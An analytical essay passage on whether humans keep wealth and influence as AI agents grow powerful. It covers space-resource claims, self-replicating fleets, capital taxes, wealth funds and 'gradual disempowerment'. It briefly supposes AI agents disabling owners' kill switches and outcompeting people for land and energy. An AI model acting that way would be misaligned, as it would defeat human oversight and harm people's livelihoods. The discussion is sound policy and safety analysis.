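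### What protected the survivors

Owners did best when they held the same kind of property as the people who had gained power. A British duke and a Manchester factory owner relied on the same courts and land law, so Parliament could not easily cancel the duke's title to his land without alarming the factory owner. It taxed large estates instead, and took more than fifty years to reach the highest rates. Samurai stipends, privy purses and Native land rights were each held by only one group, so governments could abolish or override them without touching anyone else's property.

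What the stronger side wanted also mattered. The British in India could collect revenue and keep order while a prince stayed on his throne, but settlers in Georgia and Tasmania wanted land where other people were living. Human shareholders in a data centre might be like the prince, because an AI agent can use the computers while the owners receive dividends. People who live on land that would suit a solar farm might be more like the people whose land the settlers wanted, especially if energy is scarce.

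The size of a claim also put it at risk. Japan's government could save a large part of its budget by cutting the stipends, though India ended its pensions for a few hundred princes even though they were a small expense. Human wealth will at first be worth much more than anything at stake in these cases, so people will need control over the law, like the control British landowners had over Parliament when their decline began.

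British landowners also had time to adapt. A family that lost money on wheat in 1880 could sell some fields, buy railway shares and marry a daughter to a banker's son. People can hold ordinary shares alongside AI agents, and can start before the agents become powerful, but they cannot marry into the new elite. If AI agents gain power in ten years instead of a hundred, people will also have much less time to correct a bad investment or a bad law.

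## Claiming resources that nobody owns yet

An AI agent is limited to saving and trading only where everything valuable already has an owner, and almost everything in the solar system is unclaimed. The Sun shines in all directions, and Earth blocks a disc of light 6,371 km in radius at a distance of 149.6 million km. The fraction of sunlight that reaches Earth is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun:

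π × 6,371² ÷ (4π × 149,600,000²) ≈ 0.00000000045

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If people owned all of Earth and AI agents collected 1 per cent of the remaining sunlight, the agents would have about 22 million times as much solar energy as people.

Sunlight has no commercial value until somebody can collect it. In May 2025, Brookings Register's *Capitalism and the cosmos is space a private asset?* found no viable commercial model for extracting materials in space and selling them on Earth. But machines that build more machines could change that quickly. If these machines began by using as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun, they would have to double 31 times to use the Sun's whole output. That would take 31 years at one doubling a year, or just over two and a half years at one a month. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill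 and his colleague Fin Moorhouse think that settlement of other star systems could begin within years or decades if AI causes explosive industrial growth.

### Five rules for dividing new resources

Suppose 100 people own 100 units of wealth, and new resources worth 900 units come within reach. One of them, an investor, has a market portfolio worth 1 unit, including 1 per cent of every listed company. Another owns only a house worth 0.2 units. Listed companies will settle half of the new resources, and private firms and independent AI agents will settle the rest. The table ignores the cost of settlement.

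| Rule | Investor gains | Homeowner gains |
|---|---|---|
| First possession | 4.5 | 0 |
| Common ownership, with all the income shared equally | 9 | 9 |
| Equal division | 9 | 9 |
| Auction, with a third of the value shared equally | 6 | 3 |
| Division by present wealth | 9 | 1.8 |

First possession means that whoever first takes or uses an unowned thing becomes its owner. Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights* calls this "first come, first served", and notes that one person's right to a piece of land obliges everyone else to keep off it. Under this rule, people who invest in shares benefit only from what listed companies take, and people who own only a home get nothing.

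First possession also encourages wasteful races. If two equally strong rivals compete for a resource worth 100, and each gets a share equal to its share of their total spending, each will spend 25, because beyond that point an extra unit of spending brings in less than one unit. The race therefore uses up half the resource's value, and with ten rivals it would use up 90 per cent. Forethought worries that settlers might use up the energy of whole stars to launch faster probes, though it is unclear whether this is feasible.

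Under common ownership, everyone owns the resources jointly and an authority decides how to use them. The homeowner does as well as the investor if the authority charges users the full value and pays everyone an equal dividend. If the authority's members cannot agree on any use, both get nothing. The managers might also keep much of the income, as the guardians of the Osage did.

Equal division gives each person a separate claim to use, lease or sell, but the homeowner might sell too cheaply. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to Russia after communism, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them for little. Within a decade, a few owners had gained control. The post proposes banning people from selling their claims, borrowing against them or leasing them for a thousand years. This would protect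 the homeowner from bad deals but also prevent good ones.

Equal division also requires a rule about who counts as a person. If 8 billion people and 72 billion copies of AI agents each received an equal claim, people would get only a tenth of the resources. The post suggests treating all the copies of an entity as one claimant, which would work only if somebody could identify the copies.

In an auction, the result depends on how much bidders pay and who gets the money. Bidders with 100 units of wealth between them cannot pay 900 in cash, so they would have to offer part of what the resources later produce. In the table they offer a third. Each person receives 3 from the proceeds, and the investor gets another 3 from the listed companies' profits. *AI 2040*, a plan for managing advanced AI, includes a similar scheme on Earth. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*,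 governments auction permits for computing power and robots and use the proceeds to pay a citizens' dividend.

Dividing unclaimed resources in proportion to present wealth would leave everyone's share unchanged. This suits people who already own investments, but it makes today's inequality permanent. Equal division can lead to a similar result if rich people buy everyone else's claims, which the LessWrong post says happens in the epilogue to *AI 2040*. The post argues that far more than luxury is at stake because energy could keep a mind running, so someone with 1,000 galaxies might live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. People who expect their wealth when advanced AI arrives to fix their share for ever also have a reason to take reckless risks beforehand and to oppose any safety measure that delays their profits. Critics, for example in *On Owning Galaxies*, doubt that anyone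 would honour such claims.

Governments could also distribute most resources later. *AI 2040* raises the idea of distributing 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century and another 10 per cent in a millennium. The post suggests starting with everything within 1,000 light-years, about 1/2,500 of the area of our galaxy's disc. Later generations could then correct a bad first division, if somebody could keep settlers away from the rest until then.

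### Space law in 2026

The main international law on claiming resources in space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II bans countries from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Common Wealth's *Star Wars* points out that lawyers disagree about whether this ban also applies to companies, and whether it covers material already removed from the ground.

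In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens, including companies, own what they extract in space. Luxembourg, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have similar laws, according to the Prindle Institute (2024). A company from one of these countries can own ice that it digs out of a lunar crater, though its government cannot own the crater. The Moon Agreement of 1979 treats the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind, but no major spacefaring nation has ratified it.

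The Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, also state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They provide for safety zones around a country's operations, where others should avoid harmful interference. More than 50 countries have now signed. Russia and China have not, and they defend space as common property, Brookings Register reports.

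In August 2025 a US executive order required the Commerce Department to propose a way of authorising space missions that existing rules don't clearly cover. A United Nations working group is drafting principles on space resources and is due to finish in 2027, but neither the order nor the group's work so far settles who may own an asteroid.

The ban on owning territory in space may matter little for sunlight. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, an object's owner still owns it after launching it into space. A company that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would not need to claim any territory, but nobody else could lawfully remove the panels or use the light they collected. Other countries could object that the treaty guarantees free access to space, but no global body has clear authority over the dispute.

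Current law is therefore close to first possession for anything a company can dig up or cover with equipment. AI agents cannot legally own property, so whatever they collect belongs to the company that runs them. This rule protects the human share as long as governments can enforce it, but it gives the homeowner nothing.

### Can trade undo a head start?

MacAskill fears a "seizers keepers" outcome, in which whichever country or company first grabs unclaimed resources keeps them indefinitely. He considers this reasonably likely in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). Within the solar system, a country or company could turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in resources without a war. He and Moorhouse argue that beyond the solar system, the first wave of the fastest probes could permanently control almost everything if star systems are easier to defend than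 to attack.

The size of any head start is uncertain. In an abstract on Forethought's *Our research* page, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse estimate an 85 per cent chance that growth in space gives the first mover a big lead that others can recover from, and only a 5 per cent chance that it gives a decisive strategic advantage. These estimates are judgements, and they concern rivalry in reaching space, so they are less reassuring about distant galaxies that a late starter may never reach.

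In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib replied that early owners need not stay dominant. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever can make the best use of them. An owner who hoards a resource gives others a reason to invent a substitute, and a democracy can break up a company that becomes too powerful. Goldstein and Salib therefore prefer clear, individual, medium-sized claims, even if these go to whoever arrives first. They argue that common ownership weakens the incentive to use resources well, and that very small claims are expensive to combine for a large project.

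This is a good argument about who will use the resources, but we can learn less from it about who will be rich. An early owner who sells an asteroid at a fair price is just as rich afterwards. Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which bargaining is very easy and the main remaining question is who starts with what. The oil example also depends on conditions that may be missing in space, since courts broke up Standard Oil and rivals found new oilfields. If the first settlers take every star within reach, latecomers will have none left to claim, and it is hard to imagine a substitute for energy and matter in general.

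Medium-sized claims would help more, but only if someone enforced a limit on how many each owner could hold. The American Homestead Act of 1862 gave each settler up to 160 acres, but speculators got around the limit by paying other people to file claims. AI agents could do the same by setting up thousands of companies to file claims for them.

Owners might also run out of trades that benefit both sides. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider owners who value each extra unit of resources as much as the last and don't mind when they get it. Suppose an AI agent has 70 galaxies and a human trust has 30. If the trust mainly wants nearby galaxies and the agent doesn't care where its galaxies are, they can both gain by swapping. If both want as many galaxies as possible, one can gain only if the other loses, so they have no reason to trade and the initial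 division remains in place.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect other reasons for trade to remain, since owners may want different kinds of resources or differ in how much risk they will take. Owners may also differ in patience, but trade for that reason could reduce the human share. For example, a person who wants to enjoy their wealth soon might sell a distant galaxy to an agent that is happy to wait, and the sale would suit them both.

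Goldstein and Salib answer that even owners who will always want as many resources as possible can gain from specialisation and innovation. One civilisation might work on propulsion while another works on turning matter into computers. Each year of delay puts more of the universe permanently out of reach, so faster ships would benefit both. Better technology would also let owners do more with the resources they already have.

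Suppose an agent has 90 units of matter and a human trust has 10, and each can turn half of its matter into something it values. Alone, they get 45 and 5. If sharing their inventions lets them each use 80 per cent, they get 72 and 8. Both are better off, but the trust still has a tenth of the total. If the trust can instead trade its inventions for half of the combined gain of 30, it gets 20 of the 80, or a quarter.

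Innovation can therefore change owners' shares of resources as well as the amounts they hold, but only for owners with something to contribute. A human-owned company with the best engine designs might gain a great deal. A retired homeowner would gain nothing, and neither would a trust whose inventions the agents could easily copy. Goldstein and Salib's answer shows that trade could continue among owners who always want more, but it gives little reason to expect that trade would make up for a bad initial division of resources.

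### Owning the settlers

In this example, human-owned firms start with 99 machines in space, and independent AI agents start with one. The machines build copies of themselves until they fill 100 billion sites. Each site belongs to the owner of the machine that first occupies it, and nobody trades. The firms' fleet doubles every year, and the agents' fleet may double faster. The last three columns show the human share of all sites when expansion ends, depending on how much of the agents' fleet people own.

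| Agents' fleet doubles every | Years until the sites run out | People own none of it | People own half of it | People own all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30 | 99% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 10 months | 29 | 63% | 82% | 100% |
| 9 months | 27 | 16% | 58% | 100% |
| 6 months | 18 | 0.03% | 50% | 100% |

Small differences in speed matter a lot because the fleets double so many times. If people own none of the agents' fleet, shortening its doubling time from ten months to nine cuts the human share from 63 per cent to 16 per cent. If people own the whole fleet, its speed has no effect on the human share, though it could still affect which people get rich.

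The best time to buy a stake is before launch. With a nine-month doubling time, an investor who paid for half of the agents' first machine, and kept half of every copy, would end up with about 42 per cent of all the sites. Once the machines can build their own copies, the agents no longer need outside money and have little reason to sell a stake. Holding a market portfolio, which already includes SpaceX, would not give an investor any part of a fleet that never issues shares.

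Human-owned firms could also copy the faster design. After ten years in the nine-month case, they would still own 91 per cent of the machines in space, and the two fleets together would have filled only about a millionth of the sites. If the firms matched the agents' speed at that point, people would keep their 91 per cent share to the end, but if the firms waited until the agents had overtaken them, people would keep less than half at best.

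A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes an argument that, if growth accelerates as an economy gets bigger, an owner who starts with more than half of all resources and doesn't trade could gain an ever larger share of output. This would favour people at first, since they start with nearly everything, but would favour the agents if they ever got ahead.

### What to agree before expansion

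Agreement may be easier while the resources are still out of reach. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that the prospect of far greater resources can make people less inclined to fight over their share. If total wealth grows a thousandfold, someone who keeps the same share doubles their wealth about ten times. Seizing 90 per cent of the total instead of 50 would add less than one doubling. By fighting, a person who cares less about each extra unit as they get richer would therefore risk a lot for a small gain. This reasoning fails for agents that value each extra unit as much as the last, so it would be safer to reach an agreement before such agents control much of the equipment.

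The agreement would have to specify who can make a claim, how to count copies, how large a claim can be, and whether a probe has to use a site to claim it or only reach it. It would also have to specify who owns machines built by other machines, since otherwise a chain of copies could end with no human owner. People who own no shares would need a guaranteed part of the new resources, because the other terms would do nothing for them.

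Someone would also have to enforce the agreement far from Earth. Forethought suggests that every probe leaving the solar system carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI strong enough to stop the colony founded by the probe from seizing what belongs to others. The nightwatchman would copy itself onto every probe the colony sent out. The first probes would need one, since a nightwatchman that left later might never catch up. Delaney and Taylor, who wrote the proposal, acknowledge that it could lock in bad rules for a very long time, and that a fault shared by every copy could endanger every colony. They would probably oppose the idea without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

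MacAskill suggests more modest first steps. New space laws could make any claim beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, which he thinks few people would resist today. Countries could also agree on limits that take effect only when an intelligence explosion begins or when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. The second trigger might leave little time. If the space economy doubled every year while Earth's stayed the same size, it would grow from 1 per cent of Earth's to the same size in under seven years, or under seven months if it doubled every month. MacAskill expects settlement to happen only a few years after people realise it is coming. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends starting early on a legal framework for property claims in space.

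One early sign of failure would be a single country or company controlling access to space. Forethought has discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could then stop others from following. Other signs would be safety zones that grow to cover whole regions of the Moon, national laws that extend ownership from extracted material to the ground, and a UN working group that finishes in 2027 without the support of the main space powers.

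To judge whether humans will keep their share, it would be most useful to know how fast each fleet is growing and who owns it. In the nine-month example, people still own 91 per cent of the machines after ten years, but the agents' fleet is growing a third faster than theirs. A public register naming the human or company behind every self-copying machine would let people see the problem while they still owned most of the machines and could do something about it.

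## Giving a stake to people who own little

The human share of wealth adds everyone's property together, so humans could keep 91 per cent of the machines in space while nearly everyone owned none of them. Most people today live on wages. If wages disappear, they will have to own property or depend on somebody who does.

### Who owns what

The richest 1 per cent of American households hold 32.5 per cent of household wealth, the largest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, and the poorer half hold 2.3 per cent (David Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). Household wealth totalled $184.1 trillion at the end of 2025 (National Mortgage News, *US household net worth climbs $2.2 trillion to fresh record*). An equal split among about 132 million households (Sherwood News, *The average American family is worth more than a million bucks*) would give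 each about $1.4 million. The poorer half average about $64,000. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Shares are even more concentrated. The richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, and the poorer half own 1 per cent, so the average member of the first group owns 2,700 times as much as the average member of the second. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares, even through a fund or pension plan. Only 19.0 per cent of families owned shares directly in 2025, according to David Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026).

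Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average amount per person. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount, 0.9 if one person in a group of ten has everything, and close to 1 if one person in a large group does. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for listed shares.

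If all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect an even higher figure, perhaps 0.95, because so much of poorer people's wealth is in houses, while the growth will be in companies.

For now, pay keeps income from becoming concentrated in the way wealth has. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that median family income rose 7 per cent after inflation while mean income fell 6 per cent. Income inequality narrowed slightly, although the top 1 per cent's share of wealth was near its record at the end of the period.

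The World Inequality Lab estimates that the richest tenth of the world's adults own about three-quarters of all wealth and the poorer half about 2 per cent. The average adult in Africa had roughly $8,000 of wealth in 2022, compared with about $550,000 in the United States. Poor countries have been catching up for about 75 years, because imported machines and methods made their underused workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once machines no longer need workers, which would leave countries' incomes roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. Oil and minerals would help only a little, because natural resources earn about 5 per cent of the world's income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

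### Why a head start may last

The AI researcher Rudolf Laine argues that starting wealth will matter more once AI can replace labour. At present, it is surprisingly hard to buy results, because talented people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognise, and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has far outperformed it. Able people with little money can therefore still overtake rich ones. But anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI engineer, so an investor could start hundreds of companies without finding any founders.

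Laine concludes that people who have a lot of capital when this happens will have a permanent advantage. He doubts that politics will remove it, because large falls in inequality have historically come from wars, revolutions, state collapse and plagues, and hardly ever from deliberate choice.

The size of the advantage depends on who profits from AI. In the interview with Patel, Imas compared electricity, which mostly benefited the people and firms that used it, with social media, where the platforms kept the profits. If freely available models stay only a few months behind the best ones, AI may turn out more like electricity. Goods would be cheaper for everyone, and owning a broad index of companies would be enough to share in the gains. But someone with no wage and no savings would still struggle. They could use cheap AI to start a business, but competition from everyone else doing the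 same would leave little profit for a founder with nothing else to offer.

### Would a tax on capital help?

Trammell and Patel claim that after full automation, a global, highly progressive tax on capital or capital income will be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Land and other natural resources are attractive to tax because nobody can move them abroad or stop producing them. However, a tax on them cannot raise more than they earn, which is that same 5 per cent of income.

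They would also tax large inheritances heavily and add to small ones, perhaps with a payment to every baby. Around half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing it should do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital would. Mowshowitz objects in *Dos Capital* that the richest people, or AI agents, may never die in such a world.

Albrecht thinks the claim rests on an extreme case. For capital to receive practically all income, machines must be perfect substitutes for people at everything, or capital must keep growing faster than labour forever. The second requires each additional machine to be profitable, however many already exist. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want a return of 3 per cent, each new machine must always earn more than 33 per cent of its price a year. Albrecht thinks capital's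 share of income could instead settle at 70 or 80 per cent, with people still earning wages.

In that case, workers could end up paying the tax. Suppose a machine costs 100 and never wears out. The first one adds 10 a year to a small economy's output, the second 8, the third 6 and the fourth 4. Savers buy a machine only if it earns them at least 4 after tax.

- With no tax, savers buy four machines and rent each out for 4, which is what the last one adds. Output from the machines is 28. Savers get 16 and workers get 12.
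- With a 50 per cent tax on rent, a machine must rent for 8, so savers buy only two. Output is 18. Savers keep 8, the government collects 8 and workers get 2.

Even if the government gives all its revenue to the workers, they have 10 instead of 12. An international agreement on the tax wouldn't solve this, because savers can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of moving it abroad.

The result is different if machines don't need workers. Suppose every machine adds 10, however many there are. After the same tax, savers keep 5, more than the 4 they require, so they keep building. People without capital, who received nothing before the tax, now receive the revenue. Albrecht's objection is therefore strong only while most people earn wages.

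Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital slows growth, but think the tax is worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality. In notes to their essay, they acknowledge that a consumption tax could equalise what people can spend, a point they credit to the economist Tom Holden. Only redistributing capital would equalise wealth. They also explain that "full automation" means only that machines could replace people everywhere, so some people might still work, even for high wages. This answers part of Albrecht's criticism, but not the question of what a government should do in the decades before full automation.

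In the interview with Patel, Trammell suggested that a government could tax consumption, use the money to buy shares on the open market and give them to everyone, since what it taxes need not be what it hands out. Patel worried that investors would avoid a company if they expected the state to take a growing stake in it. Buying at the market price removes most of that worry, and Trammell hoped that no populist scheme would instead seize one company because it was well known. A consumption tax would collect nothing from AI agents that never consume, but it could start building people's stakes at a time when taxing capital would still reduce their wages.

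Mowshowitz cares less about inequality than about whether everyone has plenty. If American wealth grew a hundredfold, a yearly wealth tax of 0.1 per cent would raise about $54,000 for each of 340 million people. He thinks the hard part would be staying in control and enforcing the tax.

### Control over the capital

Once a government has the money, it can give people cash, services or capital. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) order the main proposals by how much control each gives people over the assets that produce their income. Universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, and universal basic capital gives each citizen assets of their own. A kill switch would let owners physically shut down their machines.

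| Scheme | Who holds title | Who votes the shares | Can the recipient sell? | If the state or a firm turns against the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The donor | The donor | No, there is nothing to sell | The payments stop, and the recipient has no legal claim |
| Universal basic income | Private owners | Private owners | No, and the state may also ban borrowing against future payments | The state can stop paying, and a firm can move out of reach of its taxes |
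| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Officials who run the fund | No | The state can keep the dividends; a firm that moves abroad still owes them to the fund |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen | Each citizen, if the shares carry votes | Yes, unless the law limits it | The state would have to seize the shares; a firm's larger owners can outvote small ones |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Each citizen | Each citizen, if the shares carry votes | Depends on the law | The owner can switch the machines off |

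Trammell and Ho say that nobody proposes relying on philanthropy, though they can imagine robot owners who cooperate only with other owners who give to the public. At today's scale of giving, philanthropy would work only after enormous growth. Laine calculates that if American billionaires gave 1 per cent of their wealth to the rest of the world, their wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift was worth $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would take about 375 years at 3 per cent annual growth and 42 years at 30 per cent.

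Imas worries that with a basic income "it really matters who's in power", since people who cannot work would depend on officials for basic needs. Patel asked whether the same was true of any government scheme. Imas replied that someone who receives shares is a normal shareholder with property rights. Those rights give real but limited protection, since Argentina's government took over private pension savings in 2008. A special class of share held only by ordinary citizens would be easier to cancel, as Japan's government did with the samurai's stipends.

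People could use a basic income to buy their own shares, but Trammell and Ho offer three reasons to give them capital instead of cash. Many people might save too little or invest badly, particularly if they are used to living on wages. Widespread ownership could also protect everyone from a few very rich people who control most of the machines. Finally, a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, and can buy shares in private companies that are closed to them.

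People who save too little may also sell too soon. Trammell and Patel suggest that the law might need to cap the rate of spending, because anyone who used up their capital would leave themselves and their heirs with nothing to live on. A ban on selling gives the same protection, but it also stops people from selling to pay for an emergency or to get out of a failing company. A broad index fund would reduce the harm from any one company failing. It would also help with Imas's concern about which assets to choose, since nobody knows which AI companies will last.

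Kill switches are meant to replace the strike. Owners could stop production by turning off their machines, as workers can by staying at home. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a bad design would be immensely risky. One owner who switched off a 340-millionth of the country's machines would harm almost nobody else, so the threat would work only if many people acted together. AI agents that maintained the switches could also disable them before anyone tried to use them.

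### How large a fund?

A fund that pays every American $12,000 a year needs $400,000 per person if it pays out 3 per cent of its value each year, or $120,000 if it pays out 10 per cent. The table assumes that the population stays at 340 million, that the fund earns the same return as everyone else, and that other owners spend 1 per cent of their wealth a year. Amounts are in today's prices, with continuous compounding.

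| | 3% payout | 10% payout |
|---|---|---|
| Fund needed per person | $400,000 | $120,000 |
| Total fund | $136 trillion | $41 trillion |
| Share of American household wealth at the start | 74% | 22% |
| Share after 50 years | 51% | 0.3% |
| Yearly income per person after 50 years, at a 5% return | $33,000 | $1,000 |
| Yearly income per person after 50 years, at a 15% return | $4.8 million | $146,000 |

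The fund's share falls at the same speed whatever the return, but the return greatly affects people's income. At a 15 per cent return, a fund that pays out 10 per cent a year makes everyone much richer even as its share almost disappears. At a 5 per cent return, the same fund is nearly empty after fifty years. A government that doesn't know future returns should therefore set the payout below the fund's recent return and adjust it every few years.

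People lose influence over companies as their share shrinks, even when their income is rising. A fund with 22 per cent of a company's shares can often block decisions it opposes, but one with 0.3 per cent can do little. However, whoever ran the bigger fund would control most large companies. Trammell and Patel point out that state ownership need not mean central planning, since AI managers could run the companies in competition with one another. State ownership would still make control of the government extremely valuable.

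To keep a constant share, the fund could pay out only 1 per cent a year, as other owners do. It would then need $1.2 million per person, or $408 trillion, which is more than twice all American household wealth. If wealth first grew tenfold, a fund with 22 per cent of it would be large enough. A yearly tax of 1 per cent on private wealth could give the fund that share in about 23 years if it paid out nothing in the meantime. Reaching 74 per cent would take about 95 years.

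### Funds and accounts that already exist

Norway's oil fund already holds about as much per person as the 3 per cent fund in the table. It is worth $2.3 trillion, or about $410,000 for each of 5.6 million Norwegians, and owns 1.5 per cent of the world's listed companies, according to trend's *Norwegens Staatsfonds mit Milliardenverlust* (2026). It holds this wealth for "current and future generations", in the words of Norges Bank Investment Management's *The fund* (2017). The government's guideline is to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year, which would now be about $12,000 per person. The money goes into the state budget, so Norwegians receive it as public services and tax cuts and have no personal claim that they could sell.

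Pooling also spares people sudden losses. *Norway's Sovereign Wealth Fund Posts Negative 0.5% Q3 Return* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the fund's value fell by 670 billion kroner in the third quarter of 2026, or about 120,000 for each Norwegian. Most of the fall came from a stronger krone. The government can spread the effect of a bad year over several budgets, but someone living on a personal account might have to sell at a low price.

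Alaska's fund, which also began with oil money, pays residents in cash. It was worth more than $80 billion in 2025, or roughly $110,000 per resident, and that year's dividend was $1,000. The state can withdraw about 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, and around four-fifths of the withdrawal now pays for government services. In 2016 the governor's veto cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount, because legislators have to approve the money each year. Alaskans have been able to vote throughout, but they still get less than the old formula would pay them.

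The United States has begun a small version of universal basic capital. Under a 2025 law, the federal government puts $1,000 into a "Trump Account" for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into a low-fee fund of American shares, and the child generally cannot withdraw it before the year they turn 18. The child owns the account, but the fund's manager normally votes the shares. At a 5 per cent return after inflation, $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 in 18 years. A 3 per cent annual payout would then provide about $72 a year.

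From July 2026, families and others can contribute up to $5,000 a year to a child's account. A child whose parents contribute the full amount for 18 years would have about $143,000, sixty times as much as a child with only the government's payment. The accounts give more children some shares, but they could easily widen the gap between rich and poor children. Michael and Susan Dell have promised $250 each to 25 million children in areas without very high incomes, which helps a little.

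Other proposals would also give the public larger stakes. In 2021 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that large companies should pay 2.5 per cent of their value each year, in shares, to a fund for all adult Americans. After ten years the original owners would have about 78 per cent of each company. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, but left open how to pay for it. President Trump ordered a plan for an American sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, and that August the government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel. The government promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the public gained a claim on the company's value but little control over it.

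None of these American schemes would help people in countries with little capital. Imas and Trammell think such countries should buy an index of the companies that will gain from AI, either through a state fund or by helping citizens to invest. Trammell would also retrain workers, but he gives investment priority because AI could arrive quickly. A stake of $1,000 for each of Nigeria's roughly 230 million people would cost close to a year's national output and, at a 3 per cent payout, would pay each person only $30 a year. If Nigeria reinvested everything for twenty years, each stake would grow to about $2,700 at a 5 per cent return and about $190,000 at 30 per cent. The plan works well if AI makes capital very productive, but Nigerians will still need their wages if growth stays ordinary.

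## Keeping human influence over the law that protects ownership

Every way of giving people a stake depends on others honouring it later. An owner can lose her flat, or the use of it, if the registry deletes her entry, a judge sides with an intruder, the police refuse to remove him, or legislators set a tax higher than her income.

People today run the legislatures, courts, registries and police that protect ownership, and their taxes pay for most of the work. AI systems may one day do these jobs, while AI businesses supply most of the revenue. Owners would still have their titles and votes, but the institutions would no longer depend on their labor or taxes.

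### How people could lose the state without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their institutions even if no AI agent tried to seize power. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People steer these institutions on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people to run them, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Once machines do the work better, both kinds of influence weaken. Where institutions already gain by treating people badly, AI systems may pursue those gains more effectively.

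On this argument, the state depends on people for taxes, force and law. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American GDP, so a government that wants revenue has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on their neighbours, and judges and clerks, who can use their discretion. AI could replace all of them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that being needed limits how bad life can get.

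Losses in one area then cause losses in another. For example, a company might replace its staff with AI and spend part of the savings on lobbying against a rule that requires human managers. AI-written news persuades voters that the rule is old-fashioned. The government drops it, more companies replace their staff, and lobbying grows. Attempts to fix this can also backfire. If the state supports everyone who has lost a wage, they come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Duvenaud expects that many people living on a basic income would become something like full-time activists, because persuading the government would be their only way to get ahead.

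Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich, perhaps by owning capital, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to buy necessities. They give no timetable for either outcome, and their argument relies on tendencies that are plausible but that nobody has measured.

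In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit (2026) joins the critics of economists who take secure property for granted, arguing that a model that assumes stable property also assumes a government able and willing to enforce it. Kulveit adds that if an analysis assumes the usual answers to ten questions, each answer is 60 per cent likely to be right, and any wrong answer could reverse the result, the whole analysis has only a 0.6 per cent chance of holding.

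That figure treats the ten questions as independent. If most of them are versions of one question, such as whether people still control the government, the chance is much closer to 60 per cent. A reader also objected that some forecasts still hold despite the criticism, including very fast growth and a falling share of income for human workers. The criticism applies more strongly to forecasts of who will own the wealth, which is what an invested owner wants to know.

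### A land tax on a suddenly valuable plot

An owner can lose a home without anyone seizing it or even changing the law. Suppose a retired couple own their house outright and live on 60,000 a year from investments. Their country has a land value tax, which takes 80 per cent of what a plot would rent for each year if it were empty. The couple's plot would rent for 6,000 a year, so they pay 4,800.

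Then data centre operators discover that the plot is next to a good power line, and its rental value rises a hundredfold to 600,000. The rate is still 80 per cent, but the yearly bill is now 480,000, eight times the couple's income, so they have to sell.

Whether the sale ruins them depends on the tax rate, because a buyer pays only for the rent left after tax. The figures in the table hold if the new rent is permanent and investors expect a 5 per cent return.

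| Tax rate | Old yearly bill | New yearly bill | New price of the plot | Yearly income from investing that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 120,000 | 9.6 million | 480,000 |
| 80% | 4,800 | 480,000 | 2.4 million | 120,000 |
| 100% | 6,000 | 600,000 | 0 | 0 |

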